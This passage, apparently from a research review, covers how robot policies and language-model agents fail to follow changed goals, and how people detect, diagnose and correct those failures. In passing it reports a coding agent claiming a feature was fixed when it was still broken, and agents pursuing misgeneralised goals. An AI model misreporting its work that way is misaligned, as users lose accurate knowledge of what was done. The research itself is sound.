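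Some of these failures occur even when the model pursues the right goal. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs but finished the task in only 13.2%. But the old target clearly caused much of the trouble. When Fang and colleagues removed it from one set of scenes and kept the new instructions, average success across the three models rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the models had more of the necessary skill than their earlier behaviour had suggested.

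The same thing happened on a real robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of taking the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot then touched the left cup in 20% of the trials that asked for it, and the right cup in 30%. An owner who has shown a robot one chore many times and a variant of it once may see similar failures.

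A policy does not always come to rely on a cue that predicts the task. Xie and Alanwar tried to induce such reliance and failed. They fine-tuned the original OpenVLA model on the Goal suite with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square identified the task perfectly, so the policy could have stopped using the instruction. When the two conflicted, it still followed the instruction in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

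They suggest that the base model could already use instructions, and that these fitted the training data so well that using the square as well didn't improve the fit. This tested only one kind of cue and one fairly light form of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that such cues are harmless. It does support Langosco and colleagues' point that a proxy perfectly correlated with the goal in training makes it possible for the agent to learn the wrong goal, and that what the agent learns also depends on what is easiest for it to use.

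### Users who change their minds in conversation

Language-model agents answer users in text and can call tools, for example to search the web or change a booking. Users often say explicitly, partway through a task, that they want something different. Researchers can test how agents handle this by simulating the user with a program, which lets them control exactly what changes and when.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of how agents handle changing goals. In its 315 customer-service tasks, which cover banking, retail and air travel, simulated customers move through a list of goals, such as unlocking a card and then disputing a payment. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o "recovered" from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%.

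Recovery here means only that the agent acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the customer over to a human, so an agent could count as recovered without achieving anything. On a broader score for completing the same airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 69.9% and GPT-4o got 59.5%. These models are now old, and the customers usually announced their changes clearly, so the results are mostly useful as a warning about the recovery measure.

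In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) scored the final result instead. They took existing problems with known answers, made each one the last step of a conversation, and worked backwards to invent the user's earlier turns. In these turns the user reveals a detail, revises one (New York becomes Brooklyn) or switches task (from finding a restaurant to booking it). Each kind of change happens twice. Because the conversation always ends at the original problem, the known answer can still be used to score the result.

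The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the nine models, first with the whole problem in one message and then with the evolving conversation.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |
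| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 53.0 | 36.0 → 15.0 | 76.0 → 76.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 49.0 → 34.0 | 72.0 → 0.0 |

The maths results are the most striking because every model solves these school-level word problems almost perfectly when it gets them whole. The software results need more care because there were only 50 problems, so Gemini's loss is a single problem. GPT 5.1 tended to use up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking through files, so its score of zero doesn't mean that it misunderstood every user. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 calls per turn.

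Two of the six changes in each conversation only add a detail, so the drop is not due only to users changing their minds. A long conversation might also be harder for reasons unrelated to the user's wishes. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this second possibility directly. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, treats the user's intent as a set of goals and adds, deletes or replaces goals during the conversation. Some of the user's early statements give a value that a later one replaces. Others are decoys, which the user later withdraws, and the researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the score.

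The test covered eight models and 125 tasks, including programming, maths, database queries and summaries. When a single message gave the final request, the models earned full marks on 57.6–64.0% of the tasks. After the conversations with the most changes, the range fell to 18.4–26.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 59.2% to 18.4%, and GPT-5.4 from 60.8% to 22.4%.

To test the effect of length, the researchers stated the final request in the first message and had the user confirm on each later turn that nothing had changed. The average score, with partial credit, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for conversations of the same length with real changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss. However, the control doesn't separate the effect of changing the request from the effect of revealing it in pieces, because the agent had everything from the start.

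The hardest condition is more of a stress test than a simulation of ordinary use. In a calibration run with a larger set of tasks, its conversations averaged 37 turns, and a user could replace the same detail up to five times. The eight models' scores still dropped to between 28.8% and 44.8% with at most one replaced value per goal and one decoy, which is more worrying for everyday use.

An agent may fail because it has lost track of the current request, or it may know the request and still do worse after a confusing conversation. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave one model the exact final list of requirements along with the conversation, its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a clean start. They suggest that plans and partial answers based on an abandoned request can stay in the conversation and keep influencing the agent.

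These scores count failures but don't show what the agent was trying to do when it failed. The robot tests recorded which task the arm completed, so the results could show that it kept doing the old one. But in IntentFlux, a wrong answer might come from following a withdrawn requirement or from an ordinary mistake, and someone has to read the conversation and the output to tell which.

An agent that acts during the conversation may already have done part of what the user no longer wants. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user interrupts to add, revise or retract a request. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile the changes they had already made on the website with the new request. For example, if the user asks for the blue kettle instead after the agent has put the red one in the basket, the agent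 has to remove the red one as well as add the blue one.

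## Deciding whether the agent misread the goal or failed to carry it out

A shopper asks an agent for a red kettle, then changes the request to a blue one, but later finds the red kettle still in the basket. The shopper can't tell whether the agent missed the change or tried to remove the red kettle and failed. Repeating the request may help if the agent missed the change, but it does little if the agent already has the right goal and can't work the website's basket.

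### Noticing the failure

Each coding agent session produces a transcript, which is a good record of how people notice failures. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects transcripts from developers who agreed to share them, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws 5,785 sessions from it. In one session, the user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used. Another user undid the agent's finished work and asked for a completely different approach. A third sent a screenshot showing that a feature the agent had reported as fixed was still broken.

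One developer asked an agent to update a README, the text file that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands. The developer interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. It looks like the agent misread the goal, although it may have understood the request and installed the software as a clumsy first step towards describing it.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, sorts pushback by whether the user corrects the agent, rejects its work, interrupts it or redirects it. These categories describe the user's reaction but don't identify its cause. A correction, for example, can mean that the agent misunderstood the request or that it understood but made a mistake.

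How often people interrupt an agent also depends on how they work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also had a higher interruption rate, about 9% compared with about 5% for new users. People who stop approving every step have more occasion to interrupt, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users meet more failures.

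Users probably notice a misread goal more easily than a poor choice of method, because a wrong goal conflicts with something they decided, whereas they often never looked at the choice of method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

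Some people give up before they find the cause. Anthropic examined sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19% of these without getting any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, a model rated each user's expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore have lowered the user's rating, which would exaggerate the gap.

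### What a failure detector adds

A household robot may fail when nobody is watching. *SAFE* (2025) introduces a detector that could stop the robot or call for help. It reads the vision-language-action model's internal features, the numbers that the network computes just before it produces a movement. The researchers recorded these features during successful and failed runs, and trained a small network to turn them into a failure score. In the simpler of their two versions, the score at time t is

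s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over all moments τ up to t.

Here e_τ stands for the features at moment τ, g is the small network, and σ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. It needs only one label for each run, so nobody has to mark when the run went wrong.

The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds μ_t + h_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at that time and h_t is a safety margin. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the margin so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 5%, trigger a false alarm. This guarantee assumes the new runs come from the same mix of conditions as the runs used to set the margin, which may well not be true in an owner's kitchen.

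The researchers scored the detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The simpler version averaged 81.4% on the tasks it had trained on and 78.0% on new tasks, across four combinations of model and simulated benchmark. The best of the other methods reached 73.9% on new tasks. Methods that measured how much several sampled movements disagreed reached 62 to 71%. Methods that used the probabilities the model gave to its own output worked with only two of the four combinations, where they reached 54 to 62%. The detector adds less than a millisecond per decision, so a manufacturer could build it in, but an owner without access to the model's internal features could not.

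The score is a single number and doesn't identify a cause. The examples in *SAFE* are mostly execution problems, such as missed grasps, unstable movements and objects that slip from the gripper. On a real arm, the alarm came after the policy froze or the object slipped. The detector also learns from labels that record whether the robot completed the stated task. If the request was "get the fruit" and the robot delivers an apple, the label is "success", even if the user wanted an orange.

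### A test with two scenes and two requests

A user without access to the model can learn a lot by changing the scene and the request separately. For this test, the user needs a scene and request that the agent used to handle correctly, and the new scene and request on which it failed.

Suppose a robot has always fetched the apple from the kitchen counter. Its owner moves the fruit to a dining table with a patterned cloth and asks for an orange, and the robot fails. The owner then puts an apple and an orange in each place and tests each request in each place, running each of the four combinations ten times. The table lists invented counts of successful runs to show how the results might differ depending on the cause of the failure.

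| Likely source of the trouble | Counter, "apple" | Counter, "orange" | Table, "apple" | Table, "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new scene | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| The new request | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Scene and request, each by itself | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the combination | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

If the robot now struggles with the apple on the counter too, the owner should first look for a change in the robot, such as a dirty camera or a software update. Otherwise, the owner will learn the most by testing the two mixed combinations, since they already know that the old pair works and the new pair fails.

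If the new scene and the new request cause failures independently, the owner can use the success counts for each change alone to predict the count for both together. Each change alone reduces 9 successes to 3, a third of the original number, so both together should leave about 9 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1. In the bottom row, the same calculation predicts 9 × (9/9) × (8/9) = 8 successes, but the robot manages only 1. Since the robot can handle the dining table and the orange separately, the owner should look for a problem that arises only when they are combined, such as an orange that is hard to see against the cloth.

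Small differences between these counts mean little. If the robot were equally good under two conditions, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as 9 against 6 about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts). For 9 against 2, it would do so about 0.5% of the time. The owner should also alternate between conditions and return the fruit and bowl to the same spots each time, so that a change in daylight or in the bowl's position isn't mistaken for an effect of the request.

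The owner needs to record which object the robot reaches for first, because success counts alone can't show whether it misread the goal. Suppose it succeeds with the orange on the counter in only 1 of 10 runs. In the other nine, it may have delivered the apple, which suggests it misread the goal, or reached for the orange and dropped it, which suggests a problem with its grip.

Even that record can be misleading, because a conflict between scene and request can leave a robot completing neither task, as Xie and Alanwar's tests of π0.5 showed. This looks like a lack of skill. Users can check by removing the apple and asking for the orange again. If the robot now succeeds, it already had the necessary skill and the apple was interfering. Removing the old target in this way doubled average success in Fang and colleagues' tests.

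A robot that ignores its instructions can appear to understand them. Nine successes with "get the apple" don't show that the robot understands the request if it would fetch the apple whatever anyone said, so the owner should add a few runs with a meaningless request. If the robot still fetches the apple, it is taking its task from the scene. A failure on the dining table could then be a goal failure too, because the new scene may lack the cue the robot was using instead of the words. In that case, the robot would fail with the orange on the counter and with either fruit on the dining table. The scene and the request would seem to cause separate problems, when both problems came from ignoring the words.

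Sometimes users want something new but give the same instruction as before. Someone who says "get the fruit" but now wants an orange can say "get the orange" instead. If the robot succeeds, the user only needed to be more specific.

The test doesn't identify which feature of a new scene matters. The dining table differs from the counter in height, lighting and cloth, and Peng and colleagues generate counterfactual demonstrations to separate the effects of these differences.

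A language-model agent's surroundings include the conversation so far, so the simplest way to change them is to make the same request in a new session. In Zhang, Cao and colleagues' IntentFlux tests, adding an exact list of the final requirements to a conversation full of changes recovered a little under half of the score lost compared with a clean start. The rest of the loss comes from something else in the conversation, and restating the request would not recover it.

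### How often robots misread the goal

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) sorts the failures of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, by cause. Both models had trained on 40 LIBERO tasks, and the researchers tested them on 90 others, which use 74 different instructions. One person labelled every instruction that led to at least one failed run, which was 73 instructions for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5. The table gives percentages of each model's failing instructions.

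| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Asked for the middle bowl of a row on the table, the robot picks the bowl in the middle of the camera image | 47 | 50 |
| Perception failure | Asked for the milk, the robot picks up a can | 25 | 22 |
| Execution misalignment | The robot reaches the right object but moves too far or pushes too weakly | 23 | 22 |
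| Multi-step planning | The robot finishes the first step and abandons the second | 5 | 7 |

When the robot picked the wrong object, the annotator recorded a misunderstanding if the instruction described the target by its relative position, and a perception failure if it named the target directly. A robot that brings soup when asked for butter therefore counts as a perception failure, but Fei and colleagues' tests suggest that such a robot is often ignoring the instruction and repeating the usual task for that scene. The share of misread goals could be anywhere from 47 to 72% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 50 to 72% for π0.5, depending on how many of the perception failures are really ignored instructions.

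One person assigned the labels, so we don't know how often two people would agree. Each instruction also received only one label per model, even if its runs failed in different ways. Kwon and colleagues mention that "close the top drawer" failed differently each time. Counting runs instead of instructions would barely change the share of failures labelled execution misalignment, at least for π0.5, where the label covers 13 of 60 failing instructions (22%) and 64 of 328 failed runs (20%).

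The two models' shares are very similar, and Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the taxonomy holds across different designs. But both models trained on the same tasks and took the same test, which could explain the similarity by itself. The test was also more likely to expose misread goals than failures to carry them out, because its instructions were new but its scenes had appeared in the training tasks. In this way it resembles the example of the counter with a request for the orange.

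Kwon and colleagues' experiment with a real arm resembles a familiar request at the new table, but the robot failed in a quite different way. A version of π0.5 had scored 95% on picking up and placing objects in the workspace where it was fine-tuned. The researchers then moved the robot's base. The robot succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 attempts where the object still lay within the range covered by the fine-tuning data, but in only 0 to 2 of 10 elsewhere, where every failure was a missed grasp. In two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, it never got past the first step.

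The share of a home robot's failures that come from misread goals depends on whether the user has changed the request or the surroundings, and probably on the model, so nobody should expect it to always be half. Kwon and colleagues cite an early test of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general models of 2026, as a robot policy. It did well on tasks that depended on meaning, but made mistakes in lift height, approach angle and timing even when it appeared to interpret the task correctly. If robot policies come to understand requests that well, more of their remaining failures will be errors in execution.

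The label also indicates what a person has to tell the robot. For execution misalignment, the person specifies how far or how hard to move, which is why Kwon and colleagues' one-sentence correction works only for this type. For the other types, the person has to supply a target or a plan.

### Showing the user what the policy attends to

The owner of the fruit-fetching robot had to infer its goal from its movements, but a policy could display something about the goal directly. In *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, Peng, Ho and colleagues (2022) built such a policy and asked people to separate "what" failures, where the agent can't infer the desired goal, from "how" failures, where it doesn't know which actions would achieve it.

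Their policy uses attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of its input more weight than others. The weights produce a mask over the image of the scene, showing which parts the policy treats as relevant to its task. If the mask highlights the apple when the user asked for the orange, the agent probably has the wrong goal. If it highlights the orange and the arm still misses, the movement is more likely at fault.

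The researchers tested this with people in two kinds of task, one where the agent chooses among a few separate moves and one where it moves continuously. People who saw the mask inferred the type of failure significantly better than people who saw only the agent's actions. The researchers also report that fine-tuning worked better when it used these diagnoses. Peng's (2023) thesis, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, reports the same advantage over watching the robot's behaviour alone, but it adds little independent support because it comes from the same line of work and describes the same two kinds of task.

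A mask could still lead a user to the wrong diagnosis. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that π0.5 could often locate a moved object in the image, but a learned link between the object's name and its old position sent the arm elsewhere. In such a case, a mask might correctly highlight the object, and the user would conclude that the robot needs practice in reaching, although the real cause is a shortcut in how it uses the instruction. In CoinRun, the critic had learned a different wrong goal from the one that guided the agent's movements, so what one part of a system displays may not match what drives its behaviour.

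The mask also has to be part of the policy's design, so someone who already owns a robot can't add it and is more likely to get an explanation in words.

### Explaining the failure in words

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which wording helps people understand why a robot failed. In their simulation, a robot tried to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and stopped with an error. They combined six possible causes with five objects to produce 30 failures. Some causes were visible, such as an object out of reach, while others were not, such as a fault in the robot's controller.

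The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes in a first round without explanations, assuming they weren't novices. The other 70 then saw 12 more failures and had to identify the cause and choose a remedy for each. One group again got no explanation. The other four groups got explanations that named the failed action, with or without the reason and with or without the last successful action. The shortest version was "Robot could not find the object." The fullest added that the robot had finished scanning its surroundings and that the object was hidden from view.

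People improved most at finding the cause when the explanation included the reason. They did significantly better than people told only about actions, and better than people given no explanation. Mentioning the last successful action also helped people find the cause, compared with no explanation. The benefit for choosing a remedy was less consistent. With the fullest explanation, it was statistically significant for the invisible failures but not for the visible ones.

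These results are less surprising than they sound, because an explanation that the object is hidden from view already answers the first question. The study mainly shows that novices can use a correct diagnosis when they get one, and that the name of the failed action isn't much of a diagnosis. It doesn't cover misread goals, because Das and colleagues assumed that the robot had a sound plan for the right task and that something had interrupted it.

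A person or program still has to produce the diagnosis. Das and colleagues trained a model to write the fullest kind of explanation from the robot's internal data, such as its distance from the object and the status of each action. They tested the model in a simulated office that the training had not included. In a second study, with 41 people, these explanations helped people find the cause about as much as explanations written by hand did. Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also trained ten versions of the model and kept the one that did best in that same office, which makes the result look better than it should.

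Another approach is to let people ask the robot questions. In *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues gave 64 people access to a simulated robot's reasoning through question-answering and visual explanations. Their project page, *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*, covers 12 failures at a tabletop. People identified the failure more accurately with question-answering, alone or combined with visuals, than with neither. An owner who can ask which object the robot is looking for might discover a misread goal that an error message would not reveal, if the answer reflects what the policy uses.

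Other tools summarise an agent's general behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, which Das and colleagues discuss, uses short animations to show non-experts what an agent can do. They argue that people helping a stuck robot need to know why it can't do something, which a display of its abilities doesn't tell them. Whether a summary revealed a misread goal would depend largely on which clips it included. Clips from CoinRun's training levels would show an agent that always reaches the coin. A viewer would see the problem only in a level where the coin was somewhere else.

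Vision-language models can now write explanations from a recording of the run. Kwon and colleagues point to REFLECT and AHA as systems that can explain why a robot failed, but not whether a person could correct the failure. They also gave failure videos to GPT-5 mini, a small general model, and asked it to write the kind of correction that a person had written. Its corrections recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts, whereas the human corrections recovered 65 of 139 on the tasks that the policy had trained on. The model had to judge the size and exact timing of each error, so it might have done better at only naming the cause. The researchers also tested only one model and used plain prompts.

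An explanation can be wrong even when it reads well. On average, the ten versions of Das and colleagues' model produced exactly the right explanation for 82% of the failures in the new office. They often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to its neighbours, and these problems need different remedies. Das and colleagues measured people's accuracy but not their confidence, so their results can't show whether a wrong explanation makes people more certain of a wrong answer. An owner can test an explanation by trying the remedy it suggests before doing anything more expensive. If the explanation is that the mug was too far away, moving it closer should make the next few attempts succeed.

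## Correcting the agent without retraining it

If the robot can fetch the mug from a closer spot, the owner can work around the failure by putting the mug there every time. Changing the robot's behaviour would be more convenient. Fine-tuning can do that, but it requires demonstrations, computing power and access to the policy's parameters. The other option is to keep the policy frozen, with its learned parameters unchanged, and correct its behaviour from outside.

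The easiest way to correct an agent from the outside is to give it a better instruction, but Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) note in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* that human instructions often fail to produce the right behaviour consistently. They test variations of instructions on a frozen vision-language-action (VLA) policy, keep those that raise success, and train a second model to supply similar ones. This model also learns when to leave the original instruction unchanged. Rewording works only if the policy can already perform the necessary movements.

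### One sentence, added to the movement

CorrectVLA, a method from Kwon and colleagues, can make a robot move in ways its policy would not have produced. It is meant for execution misalignment, where the robot reaches the right object but misjudges how far or how hard to move.

At each step the policy outputs an action a_t, which consists of seven numbers: three for the hand's movement along the x, y and z axes, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. CorrectVLA adds a correction δ_t, so the robot carries out

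a_t + δ_t.

To create δ_t, a person watches one failed run and writes a sentence about what should have been different. GPT-5 mini then translates each clause into a dimension, a direction, a size and a time window. From "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", for example, it produces the four entries

(z, −1, more, [1.0, 2.0]).

Here z is the vertical axis, −1 means downwards, and the window is in seconds from the start of the run. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step that the robot's controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0. The researchers set these ranges after a few simulated trials, and another robot would need its own. The language model picks a value within the range, so the person doesn't have to specify the step size as a number.

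Suppose it picks 0.6. The correction grows from zero at 1.0 seconds to its full size, then shrinks back to zero at 2.0 seconds. If it peaks halfway, the vertical part of δ_t is −0.3 at 1.25 seconds, −0.6 at 1.5 seconds and −0.3 at 1.75 seconds. If the policy's own vertical output at 1.5 seconds is −0.1, the robot carries out −0.7. The correction doesn't change the other six numbers, and after 2.0 seconds the robot follows only the policy again.

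A correction only has to bring the hand to a place from which the policy can finish the task. In one simulated task, the policy π0.5 had to put a black bowl in the top drawer, but it got stuck at the drawer until time ran out after 13.3 seconds. The correction "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s" changed the first half second of the run, and the policy then completed the task. Corrections recovered 9 of the 10 failed runs with this task instruction.

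CorrectVLA reuses the same correction in later attempts at the same task, which works only if the robot makes a similar error at a similar moment each time. Recovery was lowest for "close the top drawer", where the robot failed in different ways from run to run.

| Test of π0.5 | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tasks from training | 93.1% | 96.3% (65 of 139 failures recovered) |
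| Simulation, new tasks | 27.1% | 34.4% (33 of 328 failures recovered) |
| Real arm after its base was moved, familiar object, first condition | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| The same, second condition | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| The same, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| The same, folding a shirt or stacking boxes | 0/30 each | 0/30 each |

The recovery rate on new tasks was low mostly because few of those failures were of the kind the corrections were meant to fix. Only 64 of the 328 failures came from the 13 instructions labelled as execution misalignment, and the researchers wrote corrections for only four of those instructions.

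In simulation, Kwon and colleagues retried only the failed runs and did not test whether the robot would have succeeded by simply trying again. π0.5 usually succeeds on tasks from training, so some of the 65 recoveries might have been luck. GPT-5 mini's own corrections recovered nothing in up to ten attempts, which suggests that luck played a small part, unless those corrections spoiled attempts that would have worked. The study also did not test whether a correction would cause runs that had succeeded to fail.

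The real-arm results are more convincing because the robot used the correction in every trial. The researchers wrote one correction for each group of ten trials in which the robot was failing and reused it throughout the group. Writing each correction took 40 to 80 seconds. The corrections did not help with the two long tasks, because a small push in one direction cannot give the robot a plan it lacks.

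Kwon and colleagues wrote all the corrections themselves and ran no user study. One reads "forward a little, down a little, 2.6–2.8 s". An owner may struggle to pick out a fifth of a second in a video, or to know which way is forward for the robot. A stronger or better-prompted model than GPT-5 mini might also write useful corrections. The researchers doubt that a stronger model alone would be enough, citing the errors GPT-6 Astra made as a robot policy, but controlling a robot is a different task from describing an error in a video.

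### Corrections that include a reason

A fixed push between 1 and 2 seconds doesn't depend on where the mug is, so if the mug moves, the owner may need to write another sentence. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tries to save the reason for a correction so that the robot can use it in other scenes.

In an intervention, the person takes control during a run, corrects the behaviour and hands control back. They also explain the correction, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The explanation is needed because the recorded movement alone would not show whether the problem was the mug's tilt, height or speed. The recording adds detail missing from the explanation about how the objects moved when the run was going wrong.

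A vision-language model combines the two into a cost, a number that is higher when the robot's behaviour is worse. For a correction c, the cost is

C = C_gate × (C_correction + λ C_task).

C_gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. In the mug example, it could be 1 only while the robot is placing the mug on the plate, so the robot can still tilt the mug over the sink. C_correction measures how far the scene departs from what the person wanted, such as the angle of tilt. C_task favours movements that make progress with the task, and λ sets its weight. The system calculates all three C terms from the positions of points on the objects, so the cost can still apply when the objects are somewhere else.

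The system also needs a threshold for how much tilt is too much. It uses the lowest value of C_gate × C_correction from the moments just before the interventions, counting only moments when the gate was 1. This assumes that the person stepped in because the mug had tilted too far. If the lowest values before three interventions were 12, 15 and 20 degrees, the threshold is 12 degrees. If the mug tilts by 14 degrees in a later run, the system samples several possible movements from the frozen policy, predicts where each would take the mug, and chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

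Before using a cost, the system checks it against the recorded interventions. The average cost must be higher before the person took over than during the correction, and it must have exceeded the threshold before the takeover. If either check fails, the vision-language model revises the cost. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that a cost can pass both checks and still miss what the person meant. For example, a cost based on the mug's height might pass if the person happened to lower the mug while straightening it.

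In a simulated task with a coffee mug, the method reached 84% success after 8 corrections, while fine-tuning π0.5 on interventions reached 28%. The paper is inconsistent about how many interventions fine-tuning used. The main text gives the same number for both methods, but the figure's caption gives three times as many for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned policy received its corrections in batches of ten, so it can't have had exactly eight. The difference in success is large under either count. The test used 25 scenes, so the rates correspond to 21 and 7 successes if each scene was run once.

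In three simulated tasks, with 5 to 8 corrections each, fine-tuning helped when the robot started from the same scene in which a correction had been given, but not when the objects had moved or the whole scene was new. OopsieRecover clearly outperformed the other methods in both harder conditions. However, it used the simulator's own physics to predict the result of each movement, and no such perfect predictor exists for a real kitchen.

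For tests on a real robot arm, the researchers replaced the simulator with a simpler model of how objects move when gripped. With 3 to 6 corrections per task, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of a task's stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Because this measure counts partly completed tasks, fewer than 61% of the runs may have succeeded outright. When objects had moved within a familiar scene, the improvement over the uncorrected policy was not statistically clear.

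Another simulated experiment used a single correction, to avoid hitting the coffee machine's steam handle. In ten new scenes, the researchers steered the robot towards the handle, and the system prevented the collision every time. Because every run was heading for a collision, the experiment didn't measure how often the system would interfere with a run that was going well.

OopsieRecover can't represent grip force or hidden properties such as weight. It also chooses mainly among movements that the policy proposes, though it can add a few simple movements along the main axes. If none of these movements would work, knowing exactly why the agent failed won't help.

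### Robots trained to follow spoken corrections

A robot can take corrections more directly if its makers train it to follow them. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration, using a two-armed robot. Every few seconds, a high-level policy chose a short command such as "pick up the bag", and a low-level policy turned that command and the camera images into movements. A person could say "stop" and then "move to the left", and the person's command temporarily replaced the high-level policy's.

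The robot packed three objects into a small bag, prepared trail mix and cleaned a plate, with 20 trials for each evaluation. The table gives the rise in success rate in percentage points. Each range covers the stages of a task.

| Task | While a person gave corrections | Later, without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Preparing trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

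A spoken command has no lasting effect by itself. To get the results in the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the high-level policy on the recorded commands and kept the low-level policy frozen. The high-level policy then began to issue corrections such as "open the gripper wider" on its own. This is retraining, but it needed only speech and no new demonstrations of movements.

The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics, which makes this a better test of ordinary users than Kwon and colleagues' experiments. But operators like them had recorded the robot's training demonstrations and narrated each movement, so they may have known which phrases the robot could follow. The training data for the bag task alone contained about 1,200 different commands. An owner can't expect the same results from a robot whose makers never trained it to follow commands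 like "a bit to the left".

### Correctors that need no person

A robot may fail when nobody is there to speak to it or take control. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoRe, a corrector for disruptions during a run, such as a bumped arm, a knocked-over object or a changed instruction. CoRe monitors the frozen policy's internal features and activates when they differ too much from those in successful runs.

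CoRe then goes back through its recording to the last familiar situation and computes how the policy would continue from there under the current instruction. It does this without moving the robot, by generating the camera images that the policy would receive. It also finds the smallest set of displaced objects that must be put back. The robot then moves those objects and its arm into place and returns control to the policy.

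In simulation, instructions that changed partway through a task reduced π0.5's success rate to 35.5%, and CoRe raised it to 92.7%. With physical disturbances, CoRe raised the success rate from 43.5% to 88.2%, or to 81.9% after allowing for objects that the arm could not put back itself. In five tests of 20 trials each on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded 1 to 9 times alone and 17 to 19 times with CoRe.

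These are large gains, but CoRe depends on a familiar situation to return to. It can help when someone knocks the mug over halfway through. If the mug was glass from the start and the policy has never handled glass, the recording may not contain a familiar situation.

In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use past failures to build a more permanent correction. For each task, they collected 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and GPT-5.5 marked where each failed run started to go wrong. They then trained a small add-on that adjusts the policy's internal features just before the policy outputs a movement. In situations that resemble past failures, the add-on shifts the features towards those from successful runs. Otherwise, it is trained to leave them alone. The add-on has 17.3 million parameters, 0.52% of the model's total, and the model's original parameters don't change.

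When trained with the robot's recorded runs, the add-on raised average success on four simulated tasks from 49.5% to 60.5%. Training the whole policy further on the same successful demonstrations gave 52.75%. The add-on reached only 49.25% when trained without the recorded runs, so the gain came from those runs and not just from the extra parameters. On three real tasks, success rose by 16.7 percentage points. A manufacturer could use this method more easily than an owner, because it requires access to the model's internal features and about three hours of training.

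Neither system can detect that a user's wishes have changed. CoRe follows its current instruction, and FailPatch learns from success labels, so it could make a robot better at delivering apples to someone who now wants an orange.

### Text corrections to language-model agents

People usually correct a language-model agent by sending another message. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) gave users three more options: changing the agent's plan, editing its output file directly, or editing a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria for the result. A language model updated the rubric from the user's other corrections, and the user could fix anything it got wrong.

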